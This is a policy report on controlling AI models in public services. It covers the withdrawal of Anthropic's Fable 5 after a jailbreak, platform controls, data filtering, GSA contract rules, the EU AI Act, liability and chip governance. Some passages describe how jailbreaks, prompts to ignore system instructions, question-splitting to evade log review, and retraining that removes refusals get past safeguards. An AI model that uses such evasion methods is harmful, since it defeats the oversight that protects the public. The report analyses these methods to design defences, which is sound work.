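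*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from Lutnick's letter that Anthropic accepted. The company must look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change", which gives him wide discretion. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for the government's own research.

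Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier rather than retraining Fable. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The correction and its side effects reached every user at once. The classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions as well.

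Part of the dispute arose because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if weaker models can do the same. Anthropic is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the companies that would have to withdraw their models under it are helping to write it. A public platform could still use the four points to decide in advance which faults would make it pause a model.

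### What the shutdown meant for users

The Fable case supports the main argument for central control. Once Anthropic decided to act, it took only a few hours to withdraw a model that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Customers had no say when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5. The government objected to use by foreigners, but American customers lost the model too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned companies that their services might be interrupted, especially if their software switched to the newest model automatically. Companies had to find every program that called Fable, redirect it, and check that their own rules and their promises to their customers allowed the substitute. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so a company that had prepared a fallback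 could recover quickly.

A public platform outside the United States would have been in a worse position than most. If a German city had built its advice service on Fable, the service would have stopped late on a Friday night because of a letter the city had not received and could not appeal. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, nearly all of the city's residents would have lost access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers responded by calling for the EU to secure its own AI. If the city had instead run a copy of Apertus on its own servers, the service would have kept running.

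The order also affected models that were not yet on sale. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The official process for showing new models to the government is only partly voluntary, because it is backed by a threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it.

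Few of the critics objected to all government control. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to single companies. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition".

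### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's control

The US government wanted Anthropic to use its control over a model in the Fable case, but the Pentagon had objected to that control in an earlier dispute with the company. In early March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon formally named the company a supply-chain risk. This bars Claude from military systems and from contractors' work for the military. No American company had received this label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

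Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin cancelled one designation on 27 August and held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, as Jones Walker (2026) reports. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract right after the designation and that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, both of which she thought were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

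On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk.

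Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had seen no sign of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The designation still stood in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case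 because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The majority's reasoning only partly supports the case for open weights. A customer with its own copy can retrain a model that refuses a task. But the developer has already shaped the model's behaviour through training, and the customer will want the next version. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, made a similar point at the hearing when he said AI would be "totally different" three months later. A ministry that used Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility would also depend on Public AI, which chooses the filter and can change the model's instructions. The ministry would have to run the model itself to remove the supplier's influence over daily use.

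### What a platform can do with an open-weight model

The operator of a public platform can control its service in most of the ways that Anthropic can control Claude. It can close accounts, keep logs, change the filter, rewrite the system prompt (the hidden instructions given to the model before each conversation) and remove the model. These controls differ in how fast they work and how easily users can get around them.

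The filter is usually the best place for an urgent correction, because the operator can change it without touching the model's weights. Anthropic repaired Fable this way. A public platform could in principle do the same with an open-weight model, but it would need examples of the attack, people who can train a classifier, and time to check that the new filter doesn't block ordinary questions. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, and the repair still took up to two and a half weeks. The Utility uses Amazon's filter, so its engineers can change the settings but cannot retrain it. They could retrain an open-weight filter.

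Changing the system prompt is faster still. An operator can instruct the model within minutes not to discuss a subject, but a determined user may prompt the model to ignore the instruction. This method works best against unintended harm, such as outdated advice about an election.

Correcting the model itself takes longest. An operator that waits for Swiss AI's next Apertus weights could be running a model with a known fault for up to six months. The operator could retrain its own copy sooner, but it would have to repeat the safety tests, and its model would no longer match the published one that outsiders have examined.

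Accounts help an operator control use only if a user cannot easily replace one that is closed. A scientist who loses access to Argonne's service cannot simply open another account. If Public AI blocks an anonymous user of the small Apertus model by network address, that person can change networks, and the block may also shut out everyone else at the same library or university.

Removal is simple on a single machine and less so on a platform with several partners. To withdraw a model, the Utility's engineers would take these steps:

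1. Remove the model from the gateway's list, so that new requests fail or go to another model.
2. Stop the copies of vLLM that are running it, which ends any answers in progress.
3. Ask each partner that hosts a copy to stop it and to block direct access.
4. Tell users and developers what has happened and which model has replaced it.

The first step should take minutes. The third depends on whether someone at the partner organisation is awake, so the operator needs an emergency contact at each partner. A tested fallback model has to be running already, or users will lose the service. The Fable shutdown happened on a Friday evening, so a platform with three engineers should plan for an emergency at that hour.

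### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these controls affects a copy on somebody else's machine. The developer can take the model off Hugging Face, publish a warning or release a corrected version. It may be able to withdraw the licence, but people can ignore that and keep using the file. Swiss AI asks for a name and email address before a download, so it could ask people who have Apertus 1.5 to update. The request would not reach anyone who got a copy from a friend or downloaded a compressed version made by somebody else.

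A developer could not fully withdraw a downloaded model even if nearly everyone cooperated. If 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99 percent of them delete it when the developer asks, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can put it online again for anyone who wants it. A government could make possession illegal, but that would deter companies and universities more than criminals. Some researchers hope to build controls into the chips that run models, but today's downloaded models work on ordinary hardware.

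A developer's most important safety decision is therefore whether to release the weights, and it can make that decision only once. Before releasing gpt-oss, one of the models that Argonne offers, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could be made. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what other open-weight models could do in biology. Retraining a model this way is a much better test than checking whether it refuses dangerous requests, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals. The test can still underestimate the danger, since later attackers will have better methods and more computing power.

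Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a developer will probably soon have to decide whether to publish a model that can do what Mythos did in June 2026. If it does, public platforms can refuse to host the model, but they cannot keep it from the people who most want to misuse it.

### Privacy and detection

An operator can detect misuse only if it can see what users do. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. It admits that this requirement has hurt it with customers, but says it needs the data to study and stop jailbreaks. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company can search the past month's data for other people who used it. An operator that deletes every conversation immediately can detect only later uses.

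Keeping records longer helps most against patient attackers. Suppose somebody divides a dangerous project into 12 harmless-looking questions and asks one every five days. A reviewer with 30 days of records sees six of them together and may notice the pattern, while a reviewer with seven days of records sees only one or two. If the attacker asks all 12 in an afternoon, the longer records don't help, because both reviewers see every question.

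Public AI has gone further to protect privacy by letting people use the small Apertus model anonymously. Without accounts, an operator cannot reliably connect two visits by the same person, so it could not detect the slow attacker in the example even with a complete conversation log. The operator could still notice a sudden flood of similar requests from many visitors.

A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network justifies closer monitoring than one that translates council minutes. But people ask public chatbots about their health, debts and immigration status, and some will stop asking if they believe a government agency can read the conversation. Someone who wants to misuse Apertus can avoid the logs by running a downloaded copy, so heavy logging would mostly record people who aren't misusing it.

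A platform could delete ordinary conversations within days and keep only those that its filter flags, for perhaps 30 days, under a random account number. It could also require two staff members to agree before anyone connects that number to a name. The operator should publish how long it keeps each kind of record and how often staff read them. A filter that wrongly flags many harmless questions would weaken this arrangement, because those conversations would stay on file too.

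### Safeguards built in before release

Developers who publish weights have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove than refusals. One is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place, so that a user would have to teach it that material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and did equally well on unrelated tasks. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool.

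That last result matters to public platforms because many connect their models to web search. A search tool can supply what the developer removed, so the operator has to filter the search results as well as the answers.

Later work has made the method more precise. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that unwanted knowledge collected in a chosen set of its parameters, then erased those parameters. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medicine, their largest models performed as if they had been trained with about 1/7,000 of the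 computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but all of these models were small by current standards.

Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The published model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain.

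Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find flaws to repair can usually also find flaws to exploit. By contrast, much dangerous biology depends on specialised facts, which a developer can leave out without making the model worse at most other work.

Filtering generally makes misuse harder but not impossible. It should stop most casual users and slow down small groups, but an organisation with suitable data, skilled staff and enough computing power could train the model on the missing material. Filtering also covers only the dangers the developer foresaw. If someone discovers a new danger after release, the developer can filter the next model but not the copies already in use.

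Outsiders can properly check a filter that removes dangerous material only if they can see the training data. The developers of Apertus, a fully open model, publish theirs. But a list of everything a filter removed would help attackers find that material. A developer could publish the filter's rules and the remaining data, and show the removed documents only to trusted inspectors.

### Who holds which power

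| Arrangement | Monitor use | Correct the model | Stop the service | Recall every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model, such as Fable 5 | Its owner | Its owner, for all users at once | Its owner, or a government that can give the owner orders | Its owner, unless somebody has stolen the weights |
| Closed model that a public laboratory trains and runs | The laboratory | The laboratory, for all users at once | The laboratory, or a government with authority over it | The laboratory, unless somebody has stolen the weights |
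| Integrated stack on a customer's premises | The customer | The supplier writes updates and the customer installs them | The customer, and the supplier if the contract and design allow it | Nobody, if the model's weights are public |
| Open-weight model on a public platform, such as Apertus on the Utility | The platform, for its own users | The developer issues new weights; the platform installs them or changes its filter | The platform or its hosting companies, for that service only | Nobody |
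| Open-weight model on a private computer | The person running it | The person running it | The person running it | Nobody |

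## Who is responsible in law for an open model in a public service

The developer of an open-weight model may have no contact with the people who use it, and the operator of the platform that runs it usually had no part in training it. When the model gives harmful advice, each can blame the other. With a hosted closed model, one company often trains the model, runs it and signs the contract with the customer.

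New York City opened a chatbot for local businesses in 2023. In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, so the city had a supplier to complain to. A city that downloads a model has only a licence, such as Apache 2.0, which covers Apertus. That licence offers the model without any warranty and excludes the developer's liability as far as the law allows.

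Responsibility therefore has to come from legislation or from contracts with other suppliers. The US government has relied mainly on its purchasing contracts, while the European Union has written duties into a general law.

### The American purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies use to buy goods and services. Its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), published on 17 June, contains a draft clause for contracts involving large language models. GSA officials wanted to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's account of a July hearing. They also had to carry out a 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

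The draft bound the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe its main duties. Whenever a language model processed government data, the contractor had to:

- keep that data apart from other customers' data and never use it to train or improve a model
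- process it automatically, so that no employee could read it
- give 30 days' notice before replacing a model
- report any change that weakened the model's safeguards or made its answers less truthful, within seven days of noticing it
- tell the government within 72 hours if it learned that any supplier had broken the rules
- make sure that the model was truthful and politically neutral

The contractor also had to pass many of these duties on to its suppliers, a practice lawyers call flowdown. The draft set separate terms for suppliers that were developers, operators, integrators or service providers. A contractor could show compliance by putting the terms into its suppliers' contracts or by getting signed statements from suppliers that they had met the terms. Letson and colleagues point out that these terms could reach developers who were not party to the government's contract. A contractor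 might therefore have had to ask a university that had put its model weights on Hugging Face to accept the terms.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft let a supplier keep its own safety rules, which would have mattered to a contractor with a filter like the Utility's. A March draft had barred models from refusing a request because of the supplier's policies. Letson and colleagues thought the June draft kept this ban, though it could not force anyone to retrain a model. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, thought GSA had removed the ban.

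### Two objections that leave nobody responsible

Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, objected to the clause on behalf of open publishers and proposed that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A publisher has no contract with the companies that download its model, so nobody can make it accept the clause. It also never receives the government's data, so it could not protect that data even if it agreed. A contractor that needed the publisher's signature would have to choose another model, so the clause would in effect exclude open models from federal work.

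Other trade groups supported this view. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flowdown duties for open-weight developers unworkable. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, asked GSA to exempt open-source developers who do not host a service.

Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers use other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that such a platform could be responsible for models it does not control, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued more moderately that the Coalition's members, who sell to the government, should be responsible only for what they control. They cannot, for example,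 stop a commercial model provider's staff from reading conversations.

Nvidia's argument is convincing on data protection, because a promise from someone who never sees the data doesn't protect anyone. It is weaker on the model's behaviour, because the developer alone chose the training data and may be the only party that knows about some of the model's faults.

Palantir's argument is stronger for hosted closed models than for open ones. A platform operator that downloads an open-weight model can prevent others from accessing the conversations, test the model, retrain it, filter its answers and switch it off. Neither the operator nor the developer can fully predict how the model will behave. If GSA had accepted both objections in full, no supplier would have been responsible for an open model's answers to the public.

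### The clause in force

GSA kept the clause and issued a revised version at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before it completes the formal process. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

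The new version largely follows Nvidia's principle. It drops the four roles and passes duties only to subcontractors. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the new version defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies the contractor in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that only publishes weights should fall outside this definition.

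The clause also treats fully open models better than open-weight ones. A contractor does not have to pass on the rules about foreign ownership and control for a model whose design, weights, code and datasets are all public. This exception does not cover models with only public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Apertus probably qualifies, although its developers are Swiss. The distinction makes some sense, since outsiders can look for deliberate manipulation in published training data, but the exception applies whether or not anyone has inspected the model.

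Palantir got less of what it wanted. The prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. But GSA softened the duty on the model's answers, and the contractor now has to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to put accuracy first and indicate uncertainty. A company that downloaded its model did not design or train it, so in practice the company can be judged mainly on how it configured the model. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor pays shutdown costs of at most 25 percent of the affected order.

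The government has kept the power to suspend a model at any time and to test it for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what the last phrase means (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on suppliers, though less easily than before.

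### What the EU's AI Act asks of an open model's developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the model from the service built on it. The provider of a general-purpose model is normally whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. The provider of an AI system, such as a chatbot, is whoever develops it and offers or starts using it under their own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system in its work. A city can be both provider and deployer of the same chatbot.

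Model providers have had four basic duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the two documentation duties for open models. A developer outside the EU, such as the Swiss AI Initiative, also does not have to appoint an EU representative if its model is open.

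To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users disqualifies a model. Meta's Llama licence requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission, so Llama should fail this test. The guidelines allow reasonable checks on who downloads a model and some safety restrictions, so Apertus 1.5 could still qualify even though it requires a name, an email address and acceptance of a usage policy.

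Unlike the American exception, the Act does not require an open model's developer to publish its full training data, so the same model can count as open under the European rules but not under the American one. The waiver also means that a city building on an open model is not entitled to the documentation that a closed model's developer would have to provide. The city has only the required minimum and whatever else the developer chose to publish.

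The waiver does not apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. In addition to the documentation duties, the developer of such a model must test it against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

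Apertus is not far below that line. A common estimate of training effort is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The developers trained the 70B model on 15 trillion tokens and then on another 2 trillion for version 1.5. That took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 71 percent of the threshold. A model of the same size would exceed the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. Apertus 2 could do so, which would give a group of public universities the same legal duties as a large AI company.

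The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much more useful against a hosted closed model, because no provider can recall weights that others have downloaded. The Commission may also struggle to collect a fine from a Swiss institution with no office in the EU.

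### When a public body takes on the duties

A public body that changes a model can become its legal provider. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. If a city trained the 70B Apertus further on 50 million tokens of local regulations and past answers to residents, it would be far below the threshold of about 5.7 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Almost no city will become a model provider by adapting a model in the usual way. Even if one did, it would have to document only its own changes, unless the model posed systemic risk.

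The one-third rule is based on how much compute is used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny amount of training, far below the limit. The rule protects small organisations from duties they could not meet, but it means that the Act can treat a large, harmless change more strictly than a small, harmful one.

The city is still the provider of its chatbot, because it offers the system under its own name. Even though the software is open, the city must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Its other duties depend on what the chatbot does. If the chatbot only explains the rules for housing benefit, the Act will usually require little more. If it helps officials decide who gets the benefit, it is likely to count as a high-risk system.

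The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and document how it works. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A public body deploying the system must also register its use and assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions.

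### The American testing exemption

The American government also plans to examine powerful models before release, but apparently not open ones. The White House drew up a testing framework after an executive order of 2 June 2026 and showed it to technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would cover the cybersecurity risks of leading models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-source and open-weight models. They described the review as voluntary.

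The exemption's exact scope is uncertain. Dahlkamp and colleagues do not limit it to American models. Officials told The New York Times that the government would review only closed models for now, and that this might change as the technology advances. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

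Supporters can argue that the government should spend its limited testing capacity on the most capable models, which are closed. A review could also delay American open models while Chinese developers, who have no reason to volunteer, keep publishing theirs. Public platforms would then have fewer American models to choose from. Many open developers are universities or small companies that would struggle with a long government review.

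The main argument against the exemption is that open weights need testing before release more than closed ones do, because officials could not have open weights withdrawn the way they had Fable 5 withdrawn. The exemption might also encourage a developer to publish a model's weights to avoid review.

The supporters' point about capability justifies exempting weak models, whether open or closed. A framework that tested only models above a certain level of hacking ability would exempt nearly all the models that public platforms run today. It would still apply to open models once they caught up, which may take only months. The EU's rule is closer to this approach because its waiver excludes models that pose systemic risk, although the rule relies on training effort, which is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

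A public platform should therefore not expect the US government to have tested its open model. The platform will have to rely on the developer's tests or run its own.

### A city, a cloud company and a missed deadline

Suppose a European city adapts the 70B Apertus as described above and rents servers from a cloud company. A tenant asks the city's chatbot how long she has to appeal against an eviction. It answers 30 days, but the law allows 14. She appeals on day 20 and loses her home.

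The tenant lost her home, but possibly nobody breached the AI Act. The Swiss developers probably broke no rule if they published their training summary and have a copyright policy. The city may also have complied, because it told the tenant that she was talking to a machine. The Act's accuracy requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so they may not cover a chatbot that only gave information. The cloud company supplied working machines.

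The Act does not give her a right to compensation either. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, and would not normally cover a lost tenancy. They also exclude open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Her best claim is therefore against the city, under national law on mistakes by public authorities. The city chose the model, adapted it and presented its answers as a municipal service. In a similar Canadian case in 2024, a tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

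The GSA clause covers contracts that GSA and federal agencies sign, so it would not apply to an American city. The tenant would have to rely on state law, which often protects cities from some kinds of lawsuit. The clause would apply if a federal housing agency bought the same service under a GSA contract, with the cloud company as prime contractor.

| Party | European city's chatbot | US federal agency's chatbot |
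|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI, which published the model | Copyright policy and training summary | No duties under the clause if it handles no government data |
| Public body that adapted it | Must disclose that it is a machine; many more duties if it helps decide benefits | Can test and suspend the model |
| Cloud company | Data protection duties; few under the AI Act if it only rents out machines | Must protect data, report harmful changes and make reasonable efforts on accuracy |
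| Tenant | Possible claim against the city under national law | Probably no claim for the wrong advice |

The federal agency has more power over its supplier than the European city does, but the tenant is worse off. The clause is part of a contract between the government and the company, and its remedies go to the government. The tenant could try to sue the government for negligence, but the Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits many negligence suits, excludes claims based on misrepresentation. The Supreme Court also held in 1990, in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, that a retired Navy welder could not collect benefits he had lost by following an official's wrong advice, because Congress had not authorised the payment.

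Suppose the cloud company caused the error by replacing the model with a 4-bit copy to save memory. Under the GSA clause, it would have to tell the agency within seven days if the change made the answers materially worse. The AI Act puts no such duty on a company that only hosts the city's model, so the European city would need to write the duty into its contract, and could copy the American wording. The city could also require the host to get permission before changing the weights, number format or engine, and to pay for any harm an unapproved change causes.

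Elsewhere the duties overlap. Under European data protection law, the city and the cloud company must both keep the tenant's conversation secure. Under the GSA clause, the contractor and any subcontractor that handles the data may both have to deal with the same breach. Overlap is safer than a gap, but each party may assume the other has reported the problem. The contract should therefore name the party that reports first.

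The tenant also has to prove what the chatbot told her. A platform that deletes ordinary conversations within days to protect privacy may have no record left by the time she learns that her appeal was late. The city could let residents download a signed copy of each conversation, with the date and the model version. She would have her evidence, and the city could check whether the mistake came from Apertus, the city's own training or the host's change.

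## Whether more kinds of chip weaken controls placed on hardware

A purchasing contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it doesn't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine. Because that person still needs chips, some governments and researchers want to oversee AI through the chips and data centres it depends on, an approach called compute governance ("compute" is short for computing power). This approach is easiest when only a few companies make the chips, so a public platform that buys from several makers could make it harder.

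### Why a few suppliers make control easier

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) first set out the idea in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy at almost no cost. A chip is in one place at a time, so its owner can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates. Large groups are also hard to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, in a data centre that may draw more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

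The industry is also concentrated. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and most advanced AI chips depended on TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines. A rule that these companies follow covers nearly every advanced chip.

The older figure covers only GPUs, and Nvidia's share is smaller when other AI chips are included. The research group Epoch AI, which also counts Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's chips provided much of the rest, and most of them stay in their makers' own data centres.

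Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could misuse these controls to spy on people or concentrate power, and they propose exempting small users.

### Licences and customer checks

The US Commerce Department requires an export licence for some chips, which it chooses mainly by performance rather than brand. A buyer therefore can't escape this control by switching from one American maker to another. In April 2025, for example, the department began to require licences for sales to China of both Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

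A licence applies when a chip is sold, and has little effect if someone later resells the chip illegally. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people smuggle computers containing its chips into China.

Experts disagree about how much licences achieve even when buyers obey them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers such as DeepSeek get around a shortage of chips by making their models more efficient. Schiffer (2026) goes further in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, arguing that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. But chips still seem to be scarce in China. After Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, IST's *A Changing Export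 Control Landscape* (2026) cited an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. If a change in licensing could triple a country's supply of good chips, licences still matter, even if they don't decide who builds the best model. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

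Cloud services created another gap, because a company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check who their customers are, as banks do, and report very large jobs. The Biden administration proposed such rules, but they never took effect. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department has since issued its own rule on remote access to GPU servers, which took effect on 19 November, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026).

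A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whatever chips its servers use. It can't easily recognise a front company, and it may know very little about the people its customers serve. If Public AI rents a server, for example, the cloud company can check Public AI's identity but not that of an anonymous visitor who asks Apertus a question. Using more kinds of chip hardly weakens the control that cloud companies provide, but using more cloud companies does, because each of them has to make the checks.

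### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks are meant to catch smuggling after the sale. In the most technical version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply takes only 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, provided nobody has copied its key.

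A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can delay it. The method also can't show which side of a nearby border a chip is on, or what it is calculating. If a smuggler keeps the chip offline, the regulator learns only that it is missing.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced American chips sent abroad. It is close to becoming law. Negotiators added it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the bill was going to the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected it to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds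 AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The Act may be less strict than it sounds. The Commerce Department could choose among signals from the chip, inspections of the buildings where chips are kept, and written assurances from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and requires only methods that are already feasible when the Act becomes law. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects to the text's call for "periodic" inspections, since an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to show them.

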